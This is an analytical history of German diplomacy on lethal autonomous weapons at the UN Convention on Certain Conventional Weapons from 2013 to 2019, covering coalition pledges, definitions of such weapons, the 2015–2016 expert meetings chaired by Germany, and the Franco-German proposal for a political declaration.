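# Germany's diplomacy on lethal autonomous weapons at the CCW since 2013

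## What German governments promised to outlaw

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action, though states disagree on the exact definition. Governments have discussed whether to ban or restrict them since 2014, mostly in Geneva. Three consecutive German coalition agreements, in 2013, 2018 and 2021, committed the governing parties to the *Ächtung* of autonomous weapons. The word can mean either a legal ban or condemnation, and much of the argument about German policy comes from people reading it differently.

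### The convention and its veto

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs 2021) describes the convention's purpose as restricting or banning weapons that cause excessive suffering. The convention itself provides only a framework, and the rules are in protocols that each cover a particular kind of weapon or danger, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it.

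A new protocol needs consensus, so any one party can block it by objecting. Even a state that would never have accepted a protocol on LAWS, and so would never have been bound by it, can stop the others from adopting it. The same rule covers smaller decisions, such as whether to negotiate at all. Rubner (2020), in *Diplomats vs. Robots*, blames the rule for the slim results of the LAWS talks.

States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate elsewhere, as they did on cluster munitions. Those talks began in the CCW and moved out when a ban failed to win universal support there. The resulting treaty had 110 parties when Rubner wrote, but the main makers and users of cluster munitions were not among them. Both the treaty and the absence of these states come up whenever someone proposes taking LAWS out of the CCW.

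LAWS reached the agenda in November 2013, when the CCW parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following year to discuss the issue without negotiating. Since 2017 the discussion has continued in a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), to which all CCW parties belong. The Foreign Office leads the German delegation, and the defence ministry also sends representatives.

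### Three pledges and a silence

In the same month the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) finished the first coalition agreement to include a passage on autonomous weapons. The passage grew out of a dispute over the CDU/CSU's wish to buy unmanned aircraft for reconnaissance and combat, on which the two sides had to compromise. The peace campaigner Ulrich Frey, in *Koalitionsvertrag CDU/CSU* (2013), published by Darmstädter Signal, thought the compromise fell short of an Ächtung of combat drones but would keep the government from buying any for the next four years. Frey also warned that the agreements of 2005 and 2009 had not determined what governments then did, and this caution applies to all the texts below.

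The passages are short enough to set side by side.

| Agreement | Which weapons | What the parties promised |
|---|---|---|
| 2013: CDU/CSU, SPD | "vollautomatisierter Waffensysteme …, die dem Menschen die Entscheidung über den Waffeneinsatz entziehen" (fully automated weapon systems that take the decision to use the weapon away from humans) | "völkerrechtliche Ächtung" (Ächtung under international law) |
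| 2018: CDU/CSU, SPD | "Autonome Waffensysteme, die der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind" (autonomous weapon systems removed from human control) | "Wir wollen sie weltweit ächten" (we want to *ächten* them worldwide) |
| 2021: SPD, Greens, FDP | "Letale Autonome Waffensysteme, die vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind" (lethal autonomous weapon systems completely removed from human control) | "Deren internationale Ächtung treiben wir aktiv voran" (we are actively advancing their international Ächtung) |
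| 2025: CDU/CSU, SPD | No passage in the foreign and defence chapter | None in that chapter |

In 2013 the parties promised an Ächtung *under international law*. The same parties' *Koalitionsvertrag* (2018), published by the Bundesregierung, dropped that phrase and promised a "worldwide" Ächtung instead, which is the largest change in the series. Their successors' *Koalitionsvertrag 2021 2025* used the word "international". Both words describe how far the Ächtung should reach but leave open whether it should be law.

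The description of the weapons changed too. The 2013 pledge covers weapons whose use is decided by the machine rather than a person. In 2018 the test became whether the weapon is at human *Verfügung*, a looser word, closer to "disposal" than to "control". The 2021 agreement added "vollständig" (completely), perhaps for emphasis. Read literally, the word excludes from the pledge every weapon over which a person keeps some influence, such as a button to call off the attack. The SPD, the Greens and the liberal FDP thus used the most energetic verb of the three agreements but applied it to the smallest class of weapons. They also promised early arms-control initiatives on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), which neither earlier coalition had done in its passage on these weapons.

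Campaigners noticed the retreat at once. Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021), in *New German "Traffic Light Coalition" Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action*, complained that the new coalition had avoided the terms "legally-binding" and "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners and many states use for the influence people must keep over an attack. They were disappointed because Kevin Kühnert, then deputy chairman of the SPD, and Katja Keul of the Greens had each pledged support during the election campaign for a ban binding under international law, and the Green manifesto contained a similar demand. The German campaign against autonomous weapons had also drafted a sentence for the coalition that included a legally binding ban on unpredictable systems that can select and attack people, but the coalition did not use it.

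In 2025 the CDU/CSU and the SPD governed together again under a coalition agreement titled *Verantwortung für Deutschland*. Its chapter on foreign policy, defence, development and human rights contains no sentence on autonomous weapons and no equivalent of the earlier pledges. The chapter keeps arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament as a "long-term goal". A few pages later the parties promise to promote new technologies for the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, and bring them into service, including AI and unmanned systems, "auch kampffähige" (combat-capable ones too). Omitting the earlier pledges does not renounce them, and the government can still pursue them in Geneva, but critics can no longer cite a sentence in that chapter to hold it to them.

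### What Ächtung means

Specialists have translated *Ächtung* in three ways, each implying a different promise. "Outlawing" is a fair literal translation, because the word is related to *Acht*, the old sentence that put a person outside the protection of the law. *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Dahlmann and Dickow's study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a think tank in Berlin, uses "outlawing" where SWP's German version (2019) has "internationale Ächtung". Rubner, quoting the 2018 pledge in English, writes that the coalition wants to "condemn" the weapons. Küchenmeister and colleagues translate the 2021 word as "rejection".

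Dahlmann and colleagues concluded in 2021 that, on the wording alone, the pledge need not mean a legally binding ban, and the coalition agreements support their reading. In 2018 the coalition also wanted the use of explosive weapons in densely populated areas *geächtet*, "in aller Deutlichkeit" (in the clearest terms). Three years later the next coalition backed a political declaration on that subject, a joint statement of commitments with no binding force in law. Nobody seems to have thought the verb required a treaty there. The 2013 agreement calls for the worldwide Ächtung of the expulsion of populations, which is not a weapon. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment published by the Bundestag, describes some states as demanding "eine Ächtung und ein wirksames Verbot" (an Ächtung and an effective ban). There would be little point in adding the second demand if the first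 already included it.

Dahlmann and Dickow, who had every reason to use the word "ban" carefully, wrote that the government advocated a ban under international law. The Greens and the Left Party, in opposition, also wanted a binding ban, if necessary outside the CCW and only among willing states. They put three motions to the Bundestag, which rejected them in early 2020. They objected to a non-binding text because states need not comply with it. Rubner replies that states have also broken binding treaties, and that a non-binding text can be a first step to a treaty or can in time become part of customary law.

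The pledges of 2018 and 2021 can be read as promising an Ächtung with or without a legal obligation. The 2013 pledge hardly can, because it is difficult to see how an Ächtung "under international law" could create no legal obligation, unless customary law were to supply one decades later. The political declaration that Germany preferred to a treaty in 2018 is therefore compatible with that year's coalition agreement but hard to reconcile with the 2013 one. Voters in both years may have expected a ban, because "ächten" sounds like one and German politicians had little incentive to correct that impression.

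### What counts as a LAWS

Even a legally binding treaty would ban only what its definition of autonomous weapons covers. The Bundestag's technology assessors note that people often link the definition directly to possible arms-control agreements, on the explicit or implicit assumption that it also sets the limits of what to regulate or ban. They write that states' views on the definition therefore regularly reflect their own interests and negotiating positions. No precise definition is generally accepted.

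Germany submitted its own to the GGE in 2018. The defence ministry has also put one in a footnote to its 2026 concept for AI (K-9000/102), a document that contains a rule on human control as well. The German approach is cumulative. A weapon counts as a LAWS only if it meets every condition, and the conditions include these two:

- it acts without any human influence;
- it learns from the result of what it has done.

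By comparison, Dahlmann and colleagues report that the International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further human intervention to select and attack its target. This is the definition's only condition, so the weapon does not have to be able to learn.

The difference between the two is easiest to see with a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. Suppose an operator marks a stretch of road on a map, sets the munition to look for armoured vehicles, and launches it. For half an hour, software compares the camera images with stored patterns of such vehicles. At the first match, the munition dives and explodes without anyone having seen the image or confirmed the target.

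The munition does not meet the condition of acting without any human influence, because a person chose the road, the type of target and the moment of launch, and those choices are surely some influence. It would meet the condition if the condition applied only to what happens after launch.

The munition also does not learn from the result of its attack. The attack destroys it, and its software is the same at impact as at launch. The manufacturer may use recordings from one batch to improve the next, but in that case people do the learning.

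A weapon must meet all the conditions of the German definition, so either answer alone excludes the munition. Under the Red Cross wording it is clearly an autonomous weapon, because it selected and attacked a vehicle without human intervention. Whether the 2013 coalition pledge covers it is arguable, because a person decided to use the weapon but a machine chose the target. The case that the 2021 pledge covers it is much weaker, since a weapon that a person has aimed at a particular road is not *completely* removed from human control.

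To qualify, the munition would have to launch without an order, in an area no one had chosen, survive its own attack, and then alter its own software based on the results. It is unclear who would want such a weapon. Dahlmann and colleagues point out that commanders have military reasons for keeping control, because they need the attack to serve the mission and do not want a weapon to escalate a conflict by doing something no one foresaw.

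### Too narrow to catch anything?

Critics have made much the same complaint. Rubner reports that one researcher at a 2020 hearing of the Bundestag's research committee called the defence ministry's definition too narrow, and adds that the similar definition Germany gave the GGE leaves questions open. The technology assessment of the same year found that autonomous weapons in the strict sense, which operate in a complex and changing environment without any human control, did not yet exist. It counted the armed unmanned systems already in service as forerunners. On this reading, Germany was campaigning against a weapon that nobody yet had.

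A year later, Küchenmeister, the spokesperson of the German campaign, insisted that autonomous weapons already existed and that their use was growing. Brakel, of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, said the UN had confirmed their use in Libya in 2020. The campaigners and the assessors were using different definitions, and each side's claim is true under its own.

One reason a government might want the narrow definition is military competition. Members of the Bundestag who questioned the government about the Bundeswehr's purchase of loitering munitions summarized its position as wanting to lead internationally on ethical standards while accepting that Germany must not fall behind Russian and Chinese systems. They thought these two aims contradictory, though they were asking about military AI in general, not about the definition. Still, a government that holds both views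 has a motive to keep the category of banned weapons small.

Another reason is that a flat ban using the Red Cross definition of autonomous weapons might force Germany to give up MANTIS, an air-defence system it already has. MANTIS has a mode in which it works without human intervention, and Dahlmann and colleagues count it as an autonomous weapon under that definition.

A broad definition does not require a flat ban, which weakens that second reason. Dahlmann and colleagues would define the weapons broadly and then judge whether people have enough control over each one in the circumstances. How much is enough depends on the target, the time allowed for the attack, the surroundings, and how closely people and machine work together. A system that shoots down missiles over the open sea needs less supervision than one meant to stop fighters from crossing a border on land. Under this approach,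 MANTIS would be allowed in many settings, even in the mode without human intervention.

Under the German definition, a loitering munition is not a LAWS whether it flies for ten minutes over a tank column in empty desert or for a whole day over a road that farmers and ambulances also use. Its operator can foresee fairly well what it will hit in the first case, but not in the second. The German delegation's own account of human control, as summarised by Dahlmann and colleagues, would distinguish the two cases. It does not require the operator to steer the weapon constantly, but it does require them to know enough about the system, the target's surroundings and how the system will behave there.

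German diplomats seem to have recognized some of the difficulty. Rubner notes that by 2019 Germany was among the states arguing in the CCW that regulation might be feasible before everyone had agreed on every part of a definition.

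## Germany in the chair: the expert meetings of 2015 and 2016

Michael Biontino, the German ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, chaired the CCW's second and third informal meetings of experts on LAWS in 2015 and 2016, before Germany had submitted any definition of its own. Jeangène Vilmer, who attended the 2016 meeting and had earlier written on the subject for French policy planners, recounts in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016) that France proposed and chaired the first meeting, held in May 2014. Germany had a smaller part in that meeting. The provisional agenda, the United Nations' *CCW Informal Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2014), lists it as "friend of the chair" for both technical sessions, meaning a German diplomat was to run them on the French chair's behalf.

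### What the chair could do

In November 2014 the CCW parties agreed by consensus to meet for another five days. After consulting them, the Polish ambassador presiding that year appointed Biontino as chair. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the mandate was to "discuss the questions" that LAWS raise. The chair was then to submit a report under his or her own responsibility, "objectively reflecting the discussions held". No state had to approve this report and, as in 2014, the meeting could not negotiate.

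Within those limits, Biontino drew up the programme, invited the experts who opened each session, and chose the friends of the chair. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, wrote to him in January asking him to have delegations come prepared with information on their national policies. In the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief until that spring, credits him with consulting widely beforehand.

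A few weeks before the meeting, Biontino circulated a "Food for Thought" paper setting out the issues. One of its questions was whether there should be a transparency mechanism to monitor states' acquisition of LAWS. Austria, Chile, Cuba, Japan and Pakistan sent in papers of their own, as he had suggested. Speaking for the American delegation, Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, praised the paper but said it was premature to decide where the talks should lead. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers and other documents submitted to the 2015 CCW Meeting* (2015) lists the paper under "Germany", but Biontino issued it as chair, so it is poor evidence of what his government wanted.

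### April 2015: the quarrel over human control

The campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2015), gives the fullest account of the meeting of 13 to 17 April in *Report on Activities*. Wareham counted 90 countries, three more than in 2014, while Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, reports 88. Thirty experts spoke. The sessions covered the technology, the characteristics of LAWS, the laws of war, "overarching issues" such as human rights and international security, and finally transparency and the way ahead.

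The delegations repeatedly discussed "meaningful human control". Wareham reports that 18 of the 32 states in the opening debate showed interest in the concept, including Germany. But people meant different things by it. Some meant that a person had to supervise each attack as it happened, while others thought it was enough for a person to have set limits beforehand on what the weapon could do. An operator who marks a stretch of road for a loitering munition and then lets it go has control only in the second sense.

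French delegates called meaningful human control "too vague" and preferred to discuss autonomy and predictability. Indian delegates said their doubts had deepened since 2014, and Pakistan, which wanted a ban, was "equally confused". Greece stated that the concept "is not a legal norm". The Americans wanted to talk instead about human judgment at every stage of a weapon's development, purchase and use. A Chinese delegate warned the others not to count silent states as supporters.

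The objection to meaningful human control probably went beyond its vagueness. If LAWS are weapons without such control, a rule requiring it bans them. Wareham writes that the campaign considers the requirement and the ban equivalent. The American delegation agreed and objected for that reason, telling the other parties in November 2015 that the concept was "too narrow" and tantamount to a ban, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015).

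States disagreed just as much about what to do. Cuba, Ecuador, the Holy See and Pakistan repeated their call for a ban, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them. Canada, Britain and the United States pointed to the legal reviews required by Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. Two experts invited by Biontino argued that existing law and such reviews were enough. Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross replied that states reviewing their weapons separately might apply the law inconsistently.

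On the last day Biontino presented a 27-page report. In the draft that Morley quotes, he found "a general understanding that the debate needs further deepening" and support for the CCW as the right forum, with some delegations adding that other bodies could complement it. These findings were modest for a week of meetings, but Biontino had been asked to reflect the discussion, which had gone no further.

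### April 2016: four drafts

When the parties met again in November 2015, Austria, China, the Netherlands and at least eight other states wanted to replace the informal meetings with a formal body, such as a GGE. Russia thought it "premature to step up the mandate" for what was still "virtual technology". The parties settled on a third informal meeting, again chaired by Biontino. UNODA records that its mandate included a new provision that the meeting "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016. Biontino still could not negotiate rules on weapons, but he could now broker agreement on recommendations. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016) credits Ravinatha Aryasinha, the Sri Lankan ambassador who presided in November, with getting the provision through.

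The meeting of 11 to 15 April 2016 drew 94 countries and 34 experts. Biontino sent out another "Food for Thought" paper. His programme, which UNODA published, covered current developments in autonomy, a working definition, the laws of war, human rights and ethics, and security.

Definitions took up most of Tuesday. The Swiss offered a broad one, covering any weapon that partly or fully replaces a person in tasks governed by the laws of war, notably in targeting. The British had in mind a machine that understands what its commander intends and decides for itself how to achieve it. Indian delegates called the proposals "self-serving", designed either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them, and like China and Russia they declined to offer a definition. Wareham records none from Germany either, although the Foreign Office and SWP had held a workshop on definitions in Berlin a month earlier.

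Most delegations agreed that LAWS did not yet exist, but they drew opposite conclusions from this. The Egyptians asked why, in that case, it would be difficult to ban them now. The British replied that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define".

Biontino handed out draft recommendations on Tuesday morning. After three rounds of informal consultation, states accepted his fourth draft at about ten to six on Friday evening. According to Jeangène Vilmer, Pakistan contested the first draft's "common understanding" that LAWS did not exist, and Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others objected to its description of the CCW as "the appropriate forum" for the subject. They wanted "an appropriate forum", so that states could still take the subject to a forum not bound by the CCW's consensus rule. The agreed text made LAWS a CCW priority "while not prejudging discussions in other fora".

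Biontino introduced the phrase "appropriate human involvement" into the dispute over human control. Jeangène Vilmer notes that nobody had used it before and that it was therefore more neutral. Biontino called it a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and the American "appropriate human judgment". Wareham thought it awkward. States agreed that *views on* appropriate human involvement were of "critical importance" and needed further consideration, which even a government that saw no need for human involvement could have accepted.

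The main recommendation was that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended GGE. "Open-ended" means that any interested state can take part, including states outside the CCW; it has nothing to do with how long the group lasts. The GGE would:

- identify the characteristics of LAWS and draw up a working definition;
- consider how international law applies to them;
- take up ethics, arms races, the spread of the weapons to armed groups, and the risks from cyber operations.

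The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) could agree on "possible recommendations on options". A footnote deferred the decision on how long it would meet, though many states favoured about six weeks of meetings spread over two years. Compared with the informal meetings, a GGE meant official translation of key documents and, as Wareham points out, an expectation of concrete results.

China was dissatisfied with the text but accepted it. Russia did not block the text, but called the recommendations "informal" and more formal discussions "premature".

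### Russia gives way

Biontino presented his report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee on 1 September 2016. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele 2016) lists 27 states that endorsed a GGE there, including Germany, France, Britain and China. Russian delegates reminded the meeting that the GGE was a recommendation and not yet a requirement. In April, Meier (2016) had welcomed the search for recommendations in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, but by September the US delegation considered a formal group premature. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moving forward in 2016* lists Russia as the only country that explicitly said no, which is fair only if the US objection is given less weight than Russia's.

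Jeangène Vilmer also reports a harder Russian position. Russia wanted nothing beyond discussion and did not rule out withdrawing if the process turned towards a binding instrument. It could have blocked the GGE in December but relented, and the campaign does not explain why. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) contains the decision to establish the group, with ten days of meetings in 2017. Russia probably gave up little by agreeing, since the group had less time than many states had wanted, could only discuss and recommend, and would need Russian consent for any result.

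### How much of it was Biontino's doing?

Human Rights Watch (2016), a founder of the campaign, called the recommendation of a GGE crucial and thanked "Ambassador Biontino and others" for their work. It was fair to credit others as well as Biontino.

Biontino did not originate the idea of a GGE. The CCW had used such groups for two decades, on subjects including landmines and cluster munitions, and at least a dozen states asked for one in April 2015, when he had just finished his first meeting as chair. A year later, most speakers in the opening debate supported it and none opposed it. Other states and diplomats also shaped the process. France had first brought LAWS to the CCW. Permission to make recommendations came from the parties' meeting under Aryasinha, who called it "an important step forward" (Sri Lanka's mission in Geneva, 2015). Russia gave way eight months after Biontino's last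 meeting, at a conference under Pakistan's presidency.

In four days, Biontino got states that wanted a ban and states that opposed one to accept the same page and a half of recommendations, which a single objection would have blocked. The Review Conference then instructed the GGE to adhere to those recommendations, but used only the words "takes note" for the reports by the French and German chairs. The draft he brokered therefore set the new group's agenda. A less skilful chair might have lost Russia's or China's agreement in April, and the Review Conference would have had to start again. But with this much support, another competent chair would probably have secured a GGE too.

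The chair passed from Germany to India when the conference chose Amandeep Singh Gill to lead the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Pakistan and China had asked for the chair to rotate between regions.

### What Germany said in its own name

While Biontino was chair, the German delegation made its own statements. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) lists one from him and one from the delegation on the opening day.

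On 15 April 2015 the German delegation said that future LAWS would not have the technical capability to comply with the laws of war. Two days later it said that Germany would not accept a life-and-death decision taken "solely by an autonomous system without any possibility for a human intervention", and that "the development or acquisition of LAWS is therefore excluded". Germany clearly renounced these weapons, but the class it described was about as narrow as the one in the 2021 coalition pledge.

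Germany asked other states for openness. It offered to support "a transparency instrument", suggested that the CCW help states publish their procedures for reviewing new weapons, and wanted a GGE "to discuss and propose transparency measures". In April 2016 it described its defence ministry's permanent steering group for weapons reviews and circulated a paper on how the reviews work.

Biontino seems to have kept his two roles apart on human control. In November 2015 Germany was among the states that called meaningful human control fundamentally necessary, but five months later he brokered a text that avoided the phrase. The separation is less clear on transparency. Opening the debate on next steps in April 2015, he spoke of "widespread" calls to focus on transparency. This suited Germany, but it was a generous description of the preceding discussion, in which only ten states had spoken and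 four of them, China, India, Belarus and Russia, had called the subject premature.

None of this amounts to the Ächtung under international law that the coalition had promised in 2013. Wareham's and Roele's accounts contain no German call for a ban or a new protocol, and Germany is not among the 14 states that Wareham counted in favour of a ban in April 2016. Pakistan argued that states should ban LAWS because the weapons could not comply with the laws of war. Germany started from much the same premise but concluded that states should share more information with each other. By December 2016, according to the campaign, even China had expressed support for a legally binding instrument, citing the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which on paper put it closer to the German coalition agreement than the German delegation was.

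Germany campaigned for transparency measures even though China, India and Russia contested them. It is therefore hard to defend the delegation on the ground that a country whose ambassador is in the chair should not campaign for a contested outcome.

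## The Franco-German proposals for a political declaration, 2017 to 2019

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. Germany had handed the chair to India and could now argue for its own position. It submitted a working paper with France (CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.4, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The two countries wanted the CCW parties to adopt a political declaration on LAWS rather than negotiate a treaty.

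### The working paper and the draft declaration

*Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017) records that on 15 November the French and German delegates repeated their view that a prohibition was premature. They preferred "soft law", meaning legally non-binding commitments between states.

The declaration was to contain the main commitments. According to an April 2018 summary by Amandeep Singh Gill, the GGE's chair, quoted in PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019), states would affirm that people must keep control over the use of force and remain accountable for it, and would make some commitments on transparency. Dahlmann and Dickow add that the declaration could explain in more detail how states should put the principles into practice.

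A "politically binding" code of conduct might accompany the declaration. Diplomats use "politically binding" for public promises that no court can enforce, so a government that breaks one risks only its reputation. The Belgian and Spanish delegates thought a declaration could lead to a code later.

France and Germany also proposed a committee of technical experts within the CCW. Latvia and Poland liked the idea and suggested that the committee report to the GGE and keep it up to date on the technology. Cuba and Brazil objected to the committee's limited membership, since any interested state could take part in the GGE.

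Both delegations also wanted more openness about legal reviews of new weapons, a subject Germany had raised since 2015. Mines Action Canada, a campaigning group, asked how such a review could establish that a system was lawful if the system kept learning afterwards. The question is especially awkward for Germany because, under the definition it submitted the following year, a weapon counts as a LAWS only if it learns from the results of its actions. Every LAWS under that definition would therefore keep changing after passing legal review.

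Germany called a ban premature while the governing parties' most recent coalition agreement, from 2013, still promised an Ächtung under international law. The coalition was by then a caretaker government. Four months later the same parties signed a new agreement that left out the reference to international law. The new wording fit what German diplomats were already doing in Geneva, though that may be a coincidence.

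In 2018 France and Germany turned their proposal into a draft declaration. The draft is missing from Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, which lists papers by a dozen other governments, so this account relies on what diplomats said about it. The fullest description is in a statement to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 9 October 2018, reproduced in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018). Germany and France wanted a declaration "as a first step", which would commit states to human control over future lethal weapons systems and ensure that those systems complied fully with international law.

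Compared with the 2017 proposal, the draft seems to have added a text to negotiate over and a clearer suggestion that more would follow. The word "future" also matters, because a declaration about future systems would not have covered existing air-defence systems such as MANTIS. French delegates had argued in 2017 that LAWS were purely a future technology, while Egypt, Brazil and Nicaragua did not want to exempt weapons that already existed.

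### Why a declaration?

The German case for a declaration starts from the CCW's consensus rule, which allows any member state to block a ban. By Dahlmann and Dickow's count, 28 states had called for a ban by the beginning of 2019, but the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea opposed one. Dahlmann and Dickow therefore thought a compromise such as a declaration was more likely. They also thought that without an agreement in the next year or two, supporters of a ban might take the subject out of the CCW, as had happened with cluster munitions.

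Rubner adds that reluctant governments might accept a declaration because it is non-binding, which lets them change course if circumstances change. They do not want to give up military options before they know what those options are worth. This flexibility also makes the text less reassuring to everyone else.

However, a declaration by the CCW parties also needs consensus. The American delegation told the GGE in November 2017 that it did not support developing a declaration at that time. The next day, according to *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson 2017), China rejected both a declaration and a code of conduct, and Russia rejected any concrete result, even an interim one, "particularly not a political declaration". The states whose vetoes supposedly made a treaty hopeless were thus refusing the substitute as well. In 2017, France and Germany could only hope that these governments would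 come to accept a text with no legal force more easily than a treaty.

The German argument for a declaration applies especially poorly to China. In *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'*, Shalal (2019) reports that Germany was pushing for a declaration because the United States, Russia and China opposed a global ban. Yet at the November 2017 meeting, Chinese delegates had repeated their support for a legally binding ban. In April 2018 they told campaigners that they would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production. This offer may have conceded little, since a state could still build the weapons and have them ready. Still, China was at least nominally willing to discuss a treaty, but not a declaration.

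France was one of five states that explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law at the April 2018 meeting, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018). The others were Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Germany was not among them, but it could hardly have written a joint paper with France that called for a treaty. *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*, published by the think tank ECFR, attributes the German position partly to Berlin's wish for a common line with Paris, a wish that had grown stronger since Donald Trump's election. It also suggests that Germany, still working on its AI strategy, may have been reluctant to limit its options too early.

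### The objections, and what Berlin answered

The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, told the GGE that a declaration or other voluntary measures could not substitute for a legally binding instrument. Panama thought a declaration or a code of conduct would leave gaps. Algeria wanted a treaty first and other mechanisms afterwards.

Dahlmann and Dickow report that Heiko Maas, the Social Democrat who became foreign minister in March 2018, described a step-by-step approach in which the declaration came first and a binding ban remained the long-term goal. Three supporters of a ban were willing to go along with a similar approach. Argentina would accept a declaration if it served as the starting point for a binding instrument, and Chile wanted it to include a moratorium on the weapons. Brazil was open to a declaration as an interim step, particularly if it helped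 states agree on a definition.

Russia objected that these were "still early days for this subject". A Chinese delegate complained that some people in the room were talking about unicorns while others talked about zebras and donkeys. The day before, German delegates had said, like those of Egypt, Cuba and Pakistan, that states could not wait to resolve every complexity before acting. This was a reasonable answer to the argument, but it did not address Russia's veto, and Germany does not appear to have had a plan for a declaration in the CCW if Russia kept refusing.

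Frank Sauer, a German political scientist who followed the talks with a group of scientists opposed to the weapons, told ECFR that the declaration was "in fact a good first step". But he warned that some countries might support it "with the aim of making it the last step of the talks". In that case, the talks would end without the ban that Sauer understood the coalition agreement to support.

Maas's step-by-step approach is a much weaker answer to Sauer than to Panama. Germany could sincerely say that it wanted to continue, but Sauer was worried about governments that did not, and Germany's partner, France, had just rejected negotiations on new law. Including a date for opening treaty talks or Argentina's condition in the declaration would have provided some protection. No such commitment appears in Gill's summaries or the October 2018 statement.

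### "Ban" in New York, "first step" in Geneva

Maas (2018), in *Speech by Foreign Minister Maas at the general debate*, overstated the proposal when he asked the UN General Assembly on 28 September to support "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons – before it is too late!" The Foreign Office's English text uses the word "ban", which is much less ambiguous than *Ächtung*. Germany had no such initiative. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reports that German officials later explained that the government was pursuing a declaration on human control with France, and not a ban at that time.

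Maas was more careful at an arms-control conference in Berlin six months later. He said that weapons that kill entirely beyond human control would be an attack on human dignity and "a red line that we must not cross". The plan, he said, was to establish the principle of effective human control internationally, which would be "a major step towards the global prohibition" of such weapons (Maas, 2019, *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the conference*). This is consistent with the step-by-step approach, and with the 2018 coalition agreement if *ächten* is taken to mean something short of a legal ban.

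Many people read it differently. The following week, activists from more than 100 organisations came to Berlin to press for a treaty, and some of them rallied at the Brandenburg Gate with a life-sized robot. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, told Germany, "You cannot lead from the rear." Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and co-founder of the campaign for a ban, predicted that the rest of Europe would soon follow if Germany supported one. He was probably too optimistic, since France and Britain had rejected negotiations a year earlier, and about two dozen other states, mostly European, had seen no need for new law at that point.

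Most Germans shared the campaigners' opposition to the weapons. In an Ipsos survey cited by Human Rights Watch, 72 percent of Germans opposed the use of LAWS and 14 percent supported it. Dahlmann and Dickow warn that polls on this subject often ask leading questions, but a gap of that size is hard to explain by wording alone. The survey did not establish whether those opposed wanted a treaty or would have accepted a declaration.

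The Bundestag had meanwhile considered whether the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, should support autonomous weapons, a question on which Russia and China had no say. The European Parliament had asked for a list of technologies that the fund would not support, and the first version excluded autonomous weapons. The November 2018 version, which took account of the member states' position, only required that funded research not produce weapons that violate existing international law. The Greens objected, and Keul, Bause and colleagues called in *Keine Förderung Letaler Autonomer Waffensysteme durch den Europäischen Verteidigungsfonds* for the Bundestag to take a formal position against funding such weapons. According to Dahlmann and Dickow, the Greens demanded that the government make every effort to restore the exclusion. The Bundestag referred the proposal to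 committee and rejected it in January 2019.

Governing parties in the Bundestag usually vote down opposition motions regardless of content, so the vote is weak evidence of what the coalition's members thought about autonomous weapons. But they could not use the CCW's consensus rule to excuse this vote. Two months later, EU negotiators agreed to deny funding to lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility of "meaningful human control" over decisions to select and attack targets in strikes against people. Once adopted, this rule would put into law a phrase that had been highly contentious in Geneva. The EU agreement does not show what the German government had argued for in Brussels.

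The Greens and the Left also attacked the preference for soft law directly, in the three motions that the Bundestag rejected in early 2020. Rubner answers that none of the states willing to sign a treaty outside the CCW intends or is able to develop the weapons, so their treaty would do little to stop anyone who does. Both sides had a point, since the government's declaration would have had no legal force for any state.

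### From ten principles to eleven

In August 2018 the GGE agreed by consensus on ten "possible guiding principles" instead of adopting the Franco-German declaration. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, but the group recommended only that non-binding talks continue. Dahlmann and Dickow saw the principles as a cautious first attempt at agreement that still allowed for a declaration later. In the autumn France told the General Assembly that the declaration had "wide support among States". By the campaign's count, only a handful of European governments, including Italy, Portugal and Switzerland, had expressed interest in it there.

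That November, according to SIPRI's *Conventional arms control*, Russia insisted on cutting the next year's talks from ten days to seven. In August 2019 the GGE added an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines.

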